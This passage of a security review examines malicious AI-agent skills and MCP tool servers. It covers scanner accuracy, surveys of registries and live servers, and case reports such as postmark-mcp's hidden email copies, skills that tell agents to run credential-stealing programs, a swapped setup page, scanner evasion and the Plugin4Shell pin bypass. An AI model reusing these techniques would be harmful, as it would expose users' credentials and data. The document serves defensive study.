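Truong-Le and colleagues tested how much evidence from running a skill improves a verdict. They built a system that gives a language model the skill's text, alerts from pattern rules and records of a sandbox run. They withheld parts of that evidence and compared the results on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Evidence given to the model | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
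|---|---|---|
| Skill's text only | 54 | 21 |
| Text and pattern alerts | 28 | 3 |
| Text and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox records improved both figures at once, which none of the combinations in Guo and colleagues' tests did. But the records also include steps the agent didn't carry out. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had instructions to skip any dangerous step and note what it had skipped. The system counted a skipped step as evidence of intent if the skill's own files contained it. The researchers ran each skill only once, for at most five minutes, so they didn't check whether the results would change between runs.

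One false alarm came from an error in the final judgment. The skill, which looks up research, had an installation command that fetches and runs the vendor's setup script, and it used an access key to call the service it was written for. The system labeled the command harmless in its report and scored the sandbox evidence below the malware threshold, but its final verdict was still malware, with a score of 92 out of 100.

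The same 140 skills give a second measurement of Cisco's scanner. With pattern rules only, it found 73 of the 80 malicious skills (91%) and flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones (55%), compared with 35.6% and 9.6% in *MalSkillBench*. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised even one alert of any severity, which probably explains some of the difference. The skills also differed, and the scanner's version may have too. Reports of a scanner's recall should therefore state what counted as a detection.

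The new system may do less well elsewhere. Half of the malicious skills in its test came from *MalSkillBench* and half from a collection by the security company Datadog, and many of the harmless ones had not been independently checked. With only five false alarms among 60 skills, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

### Choosing a cut-off

When a scanner returns a score, the user must decide how high it has to be before a person reviews the skill. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also flags more harmless skills. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills merged from public sources.

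At its ordinary cut-off, GPT-5.5 as a judge found 72.1% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Language models can therefore scan skills without raising as many false alarms as they did in *MalSkillBench*. GPT-5.4 mini, the model inside two of the scanners tested there, flagged 2.5% of harmless skills when Huang and colleagues used it with their own prompt, but it caught only 56.3% of the malicious ones. They instructed the judges in the prompt to distinguish attacks from authorised developer and security work. The two studies used different collections of skills, so the effect of the prompt alone is unknown.

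To reach 99% recall, GPT-5.5 had to flag 91% of the harmless skills. The judges tended to report the same few probabilities, so the threshold for flagging a skill could not be adjusted finely. SkillScreen, a small model the researchers trained for this task, flagged 22.6% of the harmless skills at the same recall.

That advantage shrank on skills from sources that SkillScreen hadn't seen in training, where catching 99% of the malicious skills meant also flagging about half of the harmless ones. One of these sources contained 90 pairs of skills that differed only in a command, which showed disk space in the harmless version and deleted files in the malicious one. SkillScreen flagged both versions in every pair, while GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless versions. A company that writes its own skills in its own style should expect more false alarms than in a published benchmark and would do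 well to measure them on skills it already trusts.

### From benchmark rates to a reviewer's queue

Malicious skills made up about half of *MalSkillBench* and more than half of the collection in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They are far rarer in a marketplace, so a larger share of alarms there are false, as with the filter on tool descriptions. As an illustration, suppose that a marketplace holds 100,000 skills, of which 267 are malicious, and that each scanner performs exactly as it did in *MalSkillBench*. (The true rate of malicious skills is unknown, but ClawHub's 206 malicious verdicts would correspond to about 305 per 100,000.) VirusTotal, for example, would flag 58 of the malicious skills (21.6%) and 100 of the 99,733 harmless ones (0.1%).

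| Scanner | True alarms | False alarms | Malicious skills missed | Odds that a skill with a clean result is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 58 | 100 | 209 | 1 in 480 |
| Snyk | 77 | 2,045 | 190 | 1 in 510 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 231 | 15,459 | 36 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Sentry, full mode | 263 | 23,362 | 4 | 1 in 17,600 |

About one in 28 of Snyk's alerts would point to a malicious skill. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing VirusTotal's alerts would take 26 hours, Snyk's about 350 hours and Sentry's more than two years of full-time work. But the two scanners with fewer alerts would miss many malicious skills, leaving about 190 in the marketplace after Snyk's scan and 209 after VirusTotal's. Even the system with sandbox evidence, at its measured rates, would raise about 8,300 false alarms to find 227 malicious skills.

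These numbers depend heavily on the measured rates used, and VirusTotal's are the least certain. If the malicious skills resembled those found in the wild, VirusTotal would catch about 235 of the 267, not 58. It could also raise far more than 100 false alarms. The harmless skills in *MalSkillBench* had already passed ClawHub's screening, which Holzbauer and colleagues report uses VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal would have flagged were less likely to be in the set. Koc and colleagues' data show that VirusTotal rated 4.4% of the skills with a clean final verdict as suspicious or malicious. At that rate, it would raise about 4,400 false alarms across the marketplace.

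A long queue of alerts is a smaller problem for an organisation that installs only a few skills. If it scans 40 skills with Sentry's full mode, it can expect about nine alerts, and someone can read nine folders. It can therefore accept a false-positive rate that would overwhelm a marketplace in order to miss fewer attacks. VirusTotal's short queue would help it little, because it would probably see no alerts and learn almost nothing about the 40 skills.

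### What a clean scan establishes

A clean result means that one version of a scanner, with certain settings, found nothing above its cut-off in the files it received. How reassuring this is depends on the scanner's recall. In the example, a randomly chosen skill has a 1 in 375 chance of being malicious before any scan. A clean result from Snyk lowers this chance to about 1 in 510, a small improvement, though a marketplace might display the result as a green tick. A clean result from Sentry's full mode lowers it to 1 in 17,600, if the scanner's recall is as high outside the benchmark. None of these studies tested attackers who adapt malicious skills to a particular scanner.

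A skill may run code that isn't in its folder. Of the 703 wild skills, 607 had the user or agent install a separate program as a supposed prerequisite. A scan of the folder covers the instruction to install that program but not the program itself, so whoever approves the skill also has to examine the program. The scan result also applies only to the version scanned.

A clean result also does not establish whether a skill has too much authority or suits the task. Among the ClawHub skills with a clean final verdict, 32.7% still carried a SkillSpector alert. One of them connects an agent to a user's health data and handles the access tokens for it. Koc and colleagues consider the clean verdict correct, and a prospective user can learn from the alert what the skill will be able to access. The organisation still has to decide whether an agent should have access to someone's health data.

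## Surveys of registries and live tool servers

The marketplace example above used an assumed rate of malicious skills. Researchers have tried to measure such rates, along with the share of servers that lack a login or contain exploitable faults. They read registry entries, analyse source code or contact running servers, and each method covers a different set of tools.

### Registry entries

Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 entries from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries hold only links, and over 99% of their 52,539 links led to the code-hosting site GitHub. Smithery supplied another 7,682 entries, and the JavaScript package registry npm supplied 6,836. These three counts add up to exactly 67,057, so a server listed both on npm and in another of the registries was probably counted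 twice.

An entry may have nothing behind it. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, and 5,405 of the Smithery entries (70%) offered no tools.

Reading entries does reveal weaknesses in the registries themselves. GitHub lets anyone claim the name of a deleted account after 90 days. In 212 cases the linked account no longer existed, so a stranger could have registered its name and put a different server at the address the registry still showed. Another 304 entries used an account's former name. GitHub redirects these links to the new name until somebody takes the old one and recreates the repository there. Together these make up about 1% of the links. Li and Gao don't report that anyone had used them for an attack.

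Some of their other warning signs are weaker. They treat 377 npm packages as potentially suspicious because each had at least 20 versions, but a well-maintained package can easily have that many. They also grouped packages whose names differ only in an ending such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`, and found different maintainers in 80.6% of 408 groups. The similar names could be the work of an impostor, or of two programmers who each wrote a connector for the same product.

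A registry entry can't show whether the server is running, what it does when called or who can reach it.

### Source code

Li and Gao also extracted 44,499 tools from the Python servers in their collection. They found 14 descriptions that contained malicious instructions, most of them apparently written as demonstrations. This is weak evidence that poisoned tools are rare, because the researchers read only descriptions with a section marked "IMPORTANT" and would have missed attacks worded differently. Many of the tools may also have been exercises, because the most common name shared between servers was `add`, which appeared 379 times.

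Searching code for accidental faults produces many false leads. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories for vulnerabilities, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable.

Researchers can get a more accurate picture of how servers behave by running the code themselves. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) gathered 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 were unique, and got more than 37,000 to run by using a group of AI agents to install and repair them. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct.

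A copy of a tool server running in a laboratory doesn't have the operator's data, access keys or login settings. Surveys of code also miss every remote server whose operator hasn't published its source code.

### Live servers

Researchers find live servers by sending an MCP message to many internet addresses and keeping those that give a valid reply. Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems, describes one such scan in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. It began collecting data on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services by 28 April and over 21,000 by 6 May. New deployments may account for part of that rise, but the scanner was also still discovering existing servers.

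Many of the services were copies or empty. In the April data, 42.6% had the same set of tool names as at least one other service, and 9.1% offered nothing. One was named "prod-corp-mcp-server" and listed what looked like a company's access keys. Censys thinks it was most likely a honeypot (a decoy set up to attract attackers) or a fabricated test. Censys never called a tool, so it doesn't know whether a tool named `run_command` would have run a command.

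For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found that 7,973 were live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program access to an account without sharing their password.

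Two researchers reviewed 100 of the servers and found one that wasn't an MCP server, so the identification looks reliable. The percentages are less certain, because Zhou and colleagues merged duplicates only by address and port. When they later checked 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they found that 387 were redundant, for instance because one operator ran several copies. They didn't remove such duplicates from the open servers, so the percentages could change if every deployment counted once.

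Scans of this kind miss local servers entirely, as well as remote ones inside company networks.

### Testing what live servers do

In *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Padilla called the servers' tools as well as checking logins. In July 2026 he searched eleven sources: public records of website certificates, GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, two package registries, three MCP directories and three internet scanners. Four runs between 15 and 24 July confirmed 640 different servers. He tested 414 of them with a program of 34 modules, of which 13 inspect what a server declares about itself and 21 send it requests.

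One module enters a fragment of database code where a tool expects a search term. On a document-search server, the reply became much larger than normal, which showed that the fragment had become part of the server's database query. After checking such results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers, and 19 of these reports were public when he wrote.

The evidence for another reported vulnerability is less direct. Padilla gave a page-fetching tool the internal address from which a cloud computer gets its access keys. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. He concludes that the server could reach the address and that the keys were therefore accessible. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect, but a failed attempt can also be slow. For ethical reasons, he didn't retrieve any keys.

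One server can have several vulnerabilities, so the 68 vulnerabilities may come from fewer than 68 of the 414 servers. The paper's larger counts, such as 38 servers with command injection (where a tool's input runs as a system command), come from automatic signals whose accuracy Padilla hasn't yet measured. He also counts 687 tools that run system commands without authentication. Censys' earlier report gives the same number for services with system-control functions, in a population some 20 times larger. This could be a coincidence, but somebody should check the figure against the data before relying on it.

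### What a missing login means

Padilla reports that 380 of the 414 tested servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. In places he calls these servers unauthenticated, but they include servers that demand a fixed token or key. His third run counted servers that let anyone call a tool without a credential, and there were 106 among 464. Zhou and colleagues' data allow the same two calculations:

| Measure | Padilla | Zhou and colleagues |
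|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 380 of 414 (91.8%) | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) |
| No credential of any kind | 106 of 464 (22.8%) | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.5%) |

Padilla's servers look worse protected than Zhou and colleagues' by the first measure but better protected by the second. His selection of servers also raises the 91.8% figure, because he left out those that answered his opening message with an authentication error, as a server with a working OAuth login often would.

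A server that only reads public information, such as weather forecasts, can reasonably be open to everyone without a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one server that a company had meant for internal use let anyone who connected query over 5,000 records in the company's customer management system, including names, telephone numbers and addresses. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so this case can't be used to estimate a rate.

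OAuth can also be present and still fail. Zhou and colleagues found 119 OAuth servers on which they could test the whole login process, and every one had at least one flaw. In 114 of them, an attacker could exploit the way new programs register:

1. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives an address of their own as the place to send the result of a login.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the server's genuine login page.
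3. The victim logs in and approves the request, and the server sends a one-time code to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can use the victim's session.

The 119 servers included only those that let an outsider complete a login. This excludes company servers with strict access rules, so the sample doesn't represent all OAuth deployments. Still, the result means a reviewer can't treat the word "OAuth" in a server's documentation as proof of protection.

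### Servers that disappear

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the run of 24 July. He attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews on hosting platforms, automated test runs and developers' laptops going offline. These are plausible causes, but the counts from his four runs suggest that some of the change came from the search itself:

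| Run | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

Between the second and third runs, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled while the number of candidates rose by 13%. That many new servers are unlikely to have appeared in three days. The search or the confirmation step probably changed, and a change in the other direction could account for part of the later fall. A server that responds too slowly or refuses a connection on one day also looks the same as one its operator has removed, and Padilla doesn't report trying the 193 again.

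The totals support the same conclusion. The last two runs together found 489 different servers, so 151 of the 640 appeared only in the first two. Those early runs made just 212 confirmations, so at least 71% of the servers they found were missing from the last two, even though the third run confirmed far more servers. Either servers disappear much faster than 41.6% in three days, or each run caught a different part of the population.

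The rate can't be extended into the future either. If 41.6% of the remaining servers disappeared every three days, about two of the 464 would be left after a month. Servers that people use for daily work presumably last much longer than previews, and Padilla's data give some evidence that different groups of servers disappear at different rates. Of the 41 servers he rated critical on 21 July, nine (22%) were missing three days later. He doesn't count their absence as proof that anyone had fixed them, since a server can return at another address with the same fault.

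### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

These surveys count different things and have different conditions for including a server, so their results shouldn't be combined into one figure for "insecure MCP servers".

| Survey | Unit counted | How it entered the survey | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Link in a registry | Someone listed it | About 1% open to takeover |
| Chen and colleagues | Server with public code | The researchers found its repository | 96.89% rated risky by scanners |
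| Zhou and colleagues | Internet address and port | It appeared in two search engines and answered | 40.55% without authentication |
| Padilla | Web address | It answered and let the tests proceed | 91.8% without OAuth |

The same program can appear in all four surveys, and many times in Zhou and colleagues' count. Censys' data can't show what share of services lack a login, because its scanner could list a service's tools only if the service let it in without a login. An average of the surveys' shares, even weighted by sample size, would not describe any real population.

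A percentage can also be attached to the wrong sample size when one paper cites another. Zhou and colleagues report that an earlier study found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, which would be about 104 servers. *AgentBound* (2025) reports that that study ran the relevant scanner on only 73 servers and found poisoning in 5% of them, or about four. With a sample of 73, the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 13%, even if the scanner made no mistakes.

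### Counting malicious skills

Skills are easier to survey because most of the evidence is in a folder that anyone can download. For *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries. Their program searches all the files in a skill for sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or sending data, and then traces whether those operations connect. In their example, each file could pass for part of ordinary troubleshooting. The instructions ask for a "diagnostic bundle", a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads the result.

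The program flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. That is 0.27% of the collection, or one in 375, the same rate used in the marketplace example. The registries had not yet confirmed the cases when the researchers published in March 2026.

If the 400 judgments are right, the true number of malicious skills is at least 400 and probably higher. Nobody read the other 149,488 skills, so any attacks the program missed are uncounted. Its test results are of limited use for estimating how many it missed. On a test set of 200 skills, it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the full collection, but there were at most 220. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge, or the program may have flagged skills less readily in the large collection. If it flagged them less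 readily, it would also have missed more malicious skills than the test suggests.

The collection covers only part of what was available. One marketplace, SkillsMP, listed over 546,000 skills by March 2026. Wang and colleagues also cite a scan of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious, and the final review on ClawHub gave 0.31%. The three figures are close, but they came from different detectors and collections, so they support only a rough estimate that current methods can recognise at least one or two malicious skills per thousand in public registries.

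### Using a survey to decide about one tool

An organisation can use such a rate to decide how much checking to do. If it installed 40 skills at random from a collection where one in 375 is malicious, it would have about a 10% chance of installing at least one malicious skill. Most organisations would consider that risk high enough to justify reading all 40 skill folders.

The same rate is a poor guide to the risk of any particular skill, because organisations don't choose skills at random and a few accounts may publish most of the malicious ones, as in Guo and colleagues' marketplace sample. A skill from a long-established supplier is probably safer than average, and one from an unknown account that asks the user to install a separate program first is probably much more dangerous. An employee can test directly whether a remote server requires a login by trying to connect and call a harmless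 tool without credentials.

Such a check describes the server only on the day it is run. Padilla's program requests a server's tool list, requests it again 30 seconds later or after calling a tool, and reports any unannounced difference. This can catch a server that changes its tools immediately, but not one that waits a week. None of these surveys measured how often a server that stays at the same address changes its tools, so they don't show how long a check remains valid. A reviewer can at least save the tool list and version with the date, so that a later check shows what changed.

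If a server disappears but its address remains in the agent's settings, the agent may connect to whoever controls that address next. This could happen with the abandoned GitHub accounts that Li and Gao found. It is safer to remove the entry and review the server as a new one if it returns.

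## Case reports of malicious and altered tools

None of these surveys measured how often tools change after someone has approved them, but security companies have published individual cases. The five cases below date from September 2025 to September 2026. Three involve real attackers, one is a test that a company ran on the public, and one is a fault in software that should have kept approved tools unchanged.

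Nearly all the first-hand evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Koi Security, which reported two of the cases, ends both reports by offering its own products. AIR, which reported another two, runs a marketplace of vetted skills. Their technical findings are fairly easy to confirm, because other people can inspect the same files and the platforms usually respond. Their estimates of how many people an attack reached are much weaker, since often only the company has the data. The companies also choose which cases to publish, so the cases can't show how common such attacks are. Claims that a certain check would have caught an attack are judgements made in hindsight.

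### Checking at one time, using at another

If someone can change a tool after a reviewer examines it but before an agent uses it, the agent may run something that nobody reviewed. Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use", and Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* applies the term to skill marketplaces.

Red Hat (2026) describes the same problem for plug-ins, which are packages of add-ons for coding agents. If a plug-in is not pinned to one version, anyone who reinstalls it gets whatever its repository holds at that moment. Red Hat adds that trust passes along a chain, as when a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server. A person who approves the skill may have looked only at the skill itself.

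### postmark-mcp: an email tool with a hidden recipient

Postmark sends email for other companies' software and publishes code for an MCP server on GitHub. A developer using the name "phanpak" copied that code and published it on the package registry npm as `postmark-mcp`. The copy had a familiar name and did what users expected. According to Koi, the developer appeared under his real name and had a history of legitimate projects.

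The developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the altered version followed on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. If both dates are right, the package had a clean record of two days, rather than the months of use that Koi suggests. In that case, the borrowed name probably did more to win users' trust than the 15 clean versions Koi reports.

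Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The server added this recipient after receiving the agent's request. An agent's log would therefore have shown a normal request to send an email and a reply confirming that the request had succeeded.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but this did not remove the copies already on users' machines. Paubox reports that Postmark said the package was not its own and that its services were unaffected.

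Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied each day, but calls this a guess. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% were in active use, each by a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The only measured figure is npm's count of 1,643 total downloads, which includes the clean versions and any repeated downloads by the same user or by automated systems.

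Checking Postmark's own site for the package would have exposed the impostor before installation. Pinning an early version would have kept out the extra line of code. A company that had already installed version 1.0.16 could have sent a test message and compared the recipients in the mail service's log with the recipient the agent had specified. Reading the tool's description would have helped little, because the developer didn't need to change it to add the line.

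### ClawHub: skills that were malicious from the start

Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on the ClawHub marketplace in early February 2026 and classified 341 as malicious. It attributes 335 of them to one campaign. The campaign's skills gained trust through professional-looking documentation and names that suggested popular uses, such as summarising videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets. Twenty-nine of the malicious skills had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line program.

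These skills were malicious from the start. Their instructions required the user to first install another program, which the attackers kept outside the skill's folder. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which prevents automated scanners from reading the contents. Mac users received a known type of password-stealing malware. The attackers could also have replaced either program at any time without changing the skill.

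The existence of malicious skills on ClawHub is well established because several organisations noticed the attacks independently. Snyk notes that OpenSourceMalware had documented a campaign of more than 30 skills, and Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reports that Trend Micro separately confirmed the password-stealing malware.

The exact number of malicious skills is less certain. Koi wrote its report in the voice of an OpenClaw agent and says in it that a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. But the report's category counts add up to 345, not the total of 341, perhaps because some skills belong to two categories. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender, which estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, compared with 12% in Koi's audit.

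Koi's figure counts skills, not the people who installed them. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of one imitation of ClawHub's program. ClawHub removed the original entry on 3 February, but this variant was still online when Snyk published.

On 16 February, Koi updated its count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, while the share had fallen from 12% to below 8%. The final review of ClawHub's skills at the end of May, described earlier, classified 0.31% as malicious. These figures can't show whether attackers lost interest, because the detectors differed and the May review didn't include skills that the marketplace had already removed.

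A reviewer who read the installation instructions could have asked why a video summariser needed a program from an unrelated account. Pinning would not have helped, because the first version was already malicious.

### AIR's test skill: clean files, changed web page

AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage to test the signals people use to decide whether a skill is safe. The skill's stated purpose was to create web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a repository that had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the repository's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers (The Hacker News (2026)).

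The skill's folder contained nothing harmful, and every scanner AIR tried rated it safe. The skill told the agent to install a software kit by following instructions on a web page whose address AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

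The press accounts don't mention any user or marketplace discovering the change. AIR disclosed the test itself in June 2026. From the email addresses its script sent back, it counted about 26,000 affected agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside AIR has confirmed that number. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* said the test had "seized control" of over 26,000 agents, but the script only collected email addresses. A harmful script could have done far more within each agent's access, though AIR didn't demonstrate such control on 26,000 machines.

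The Hacker News reports that three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had independently bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners connected to the marketplace skills.sh. Trail of Bits said this was possible because a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep rewriting one until it passes. AIR did not need to rewrite its package, because the scanners checked only the submitted files.

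A reviewer would have caught this skill by looking up who owned the linked address, since Google's real Stitch site is on a Google domain. Scanning the skill's folder again after the swap would have given the same clean result, because no file in it had changed. If a link's owner is honest but might later lose control of the site, a reviewer could save a copy of the page alongside the skill and have the agent read that copy.

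### skills.sh: installs collected before the attack

The attacker in Zenity's case began with Paperclip, a legitimate and popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills. On 2 July 2026 the attacker created a GitHub organisation with almost the same name as Paperclip's and copied the whole project into it. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, with their text unchanged.

On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the copied skills, with instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched the computer for passwords and access keys. The main instruction file of each skill still described ordinary work, and an agent would open the guide only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Some skills also referred the agent to another skill for setup, so an agent could reach the harmful command from a skill that did not contain it.

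Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August, while running a batch of skills in a monitored environment for a conference talk. Vercel, which operates skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The removal supports Zenity's finding that the files were malicious.

The same attacker had also published two packages on PyPI, the Python package registry. Other researchers reported the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills sent stolen data to the same address as the packages, but they stayed online for 22 days after the harmful guide appeared and were on the site's trending list for part of that time.

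By 2 August the skills' install counters totalled more than 1.7 million. Zenity warns that these are not separate users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. In its figures for 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the family of six had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, individual skills repeatedly showed nearly 300,000 each. People or automated systems were probably installing the skills as a set, with the site counting each installation once per skill. If so, the 1.7 million represents roughly 300,000 installations of the set.

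Even that would overstate the number of victims. One person can install a set several times, and some of the installs came before the harmful guide existed. One of the skills already had 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after an unknown account made the copy, so automated installs may account for part of the total. Loading a skill also didn't expose anyone's passwords unless the agent followed the setup guide or ran the attacker's altered copy of Paperclip.

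Checking the organisation's name against Paperclip's real one would have caught the impostor on the first day. Comparing the installed files with those of 5 July would have revealed the new guide, as long as the comparison covered the whole folder. A reviewer who read only each skill's main file would have missed the command.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that agents did not verify

Plugin marketplaces pin plugins with git, the program most developers use to track versions of code. Git identifies each saved version by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from the version's contents. A marketplace reviews one version and records its hash, and the agent should then install exactly that version.

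In May 2026, AIR found that four coding agents requested the approved version of a plugin but didn't check which version they received. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains the weakness in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. These agents requested the version by its recorded hash, but developers can give a git branch a name that looks exactly like a hash. When both exist, git may use the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. The fourth agent, Google's Gemini CLI, had a different weakness with the same result.

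A plugin affected by this fault would have been trusted because it had passed a review. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes AIR as explaining that the altered code reaches existing users when the marketplace changes the recorded hash. An attacker would therefore have had to wait for the marketplace to approve an update or for a new user to install the plugin.

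AIR reported the fault to the four companies in June and published its findings on 17 September. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, which is good evidence that the fault was real. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Google decided to retire Gemini CLI without fixing it.

GitHub replied that its site doesn't allow names that imitate hashes, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which do allow such names. For the three agents with this weakness, GitHub's rule protected plugins hosted on GitHub, but plugins on Bitbucket or a company's own git server could be vulnerable.

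The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline refers to the number of agents that had the fault. AIR's evidence for the attack is a set of working demonstrations. In separate research that it calls SkillJacking, AIR reports that repository takeovers had affected 925 skills in use and reached 134,000 agents. It uses these numbers to argue that attackers could get the control over a repository that Plugin4Shell requires. All these figures come from AIR, and news reports that repeat them are not independent confirmation.

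One extra line in the agent's software can close the gap by comparing the version on disk with the approved hash after the code is fetched, and stopping if they differ. AIR argues that a marketplace can't guarantee this protection, because the comparison has to happen on the machine where the agent installs the plugin. A marketplace could accept only GitHub repositories, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

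### What pinning can and cannot guarantee

A verified pin guarantees that the agent has the same files as the reviewer. It doesn't show that the reviewer judged those files correctly, and it doesn't cover material that the files tell the agent to fetch. Its value would have differed greatly across the five cases:

| Case | What a verified pin would have fixed in place | What could still have caused harm |
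|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | A clean version, if chosen before the change | Nothing in the reported attack |
| ClawHub | Malicious instructions | The program outside the folder |
| AIR's test skill | A folder that never changed | The rewritten web page |
| skills.sh | Clean skills, if pinned before 11 July | The downloaded program, if pinned later |
| Plugin4Shell | The reviewed plugin | Anything the plugin fetched when it ran |

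The pin also has to cover everything the reviewer relied on. A package often loads other packages, and if their versions can change, they can bring in new code even when the main package stays the same. In the skills.sh case, the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding project on 6 July, five days before changing the skills. Someone who pinned the whole project on 8 July would have kept the clean skills but also the malicious code.

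Pinning files doesn't help with a remote server. If `postmark-mcp` had been one, its developer could have added the hidden recipient without releasing a new version. An agent's software can detect a changed description by saving a hash of each tool's name, description and inputs, or by verifying a signature on them where the server provides one. But an email tool can start sending copies to someone else without changing its description, and that would show only in its behaviour or the mail service's records.

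Pinning also delays repairs. A company that had pinned Claude Code to a version before 2.1.179 would have kept the fault that made its plugin pins unreliable. Someone has to update the pins, and each update needs another review. The review can be quick if the reviewer looks at what changed between the two versions, which for version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` was one added line.

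## Controls that guidance recommends, and the evidence for them

Pinning is one of many controls that government agencies and technology companies recommend for agents' tools. Their advice covers the whole time a tool is in an organisation, but little of it is backed by measurements. Most of it is based on known attacks and long experience with ordinary software.

### One email tool, from request to removal

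Suppose the furniture supplier from the earlier example wants its agent to email customers about their deliveries. The agent needs a `send_email` tool, and the company's mail provider publishes a local MCP server that offers one. The table lists ten steps for this invented case, combining advice from several documents.

| Step | Decision about `send_email` | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Allow delivery updates, but no advertising | Purpose, agent, data involved |
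| 2. Named owner | The head of customer service takes responsibility | Name, deputy, date of next review |
| 3. Supplier check | Accept the server linked from the mail provider's own site; reject a package with a similar name | Publisher, download address, latest release |
| 4. Review of code and text | Accept version 2.3 with its optional usage reports switched off | Hash, full description, addresses the code contacts |
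| 5. Narrow credentials | Permit sending from one address; forbid reading mail | Permissions, lifetime of the token |
| 6. Test in isolation | Pass, because messages reached only the intended test mailboxes | Test inputs, calls, mail service's log |
| 7. Entry in an enforced list | Allow this agent 50 messages an hour, only to the address on the order | Version, rules, data classification, expiry date |
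| 8. Monitoring | Investigate any recipient in the mail log that the agent didn't specify | Calls, arguments, identities, alerts |
| 9. Re-approval after change | Keep version 2.3 until someone has reviewed 2.4, which adds a field for hidden copies | Differences between versions, new decision |
| 10. Removal | Cancel the token and delete the entry when the company changes its mail provider | Date, proof that a test call fails |

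A written request and a named owner are ordinary management practice, and the case for them rests on judgement. The request gives a reviewer a stated purpose to compare the tool with, and the owner is responsible for acting on the expiry date, which would otherwise achieve little.

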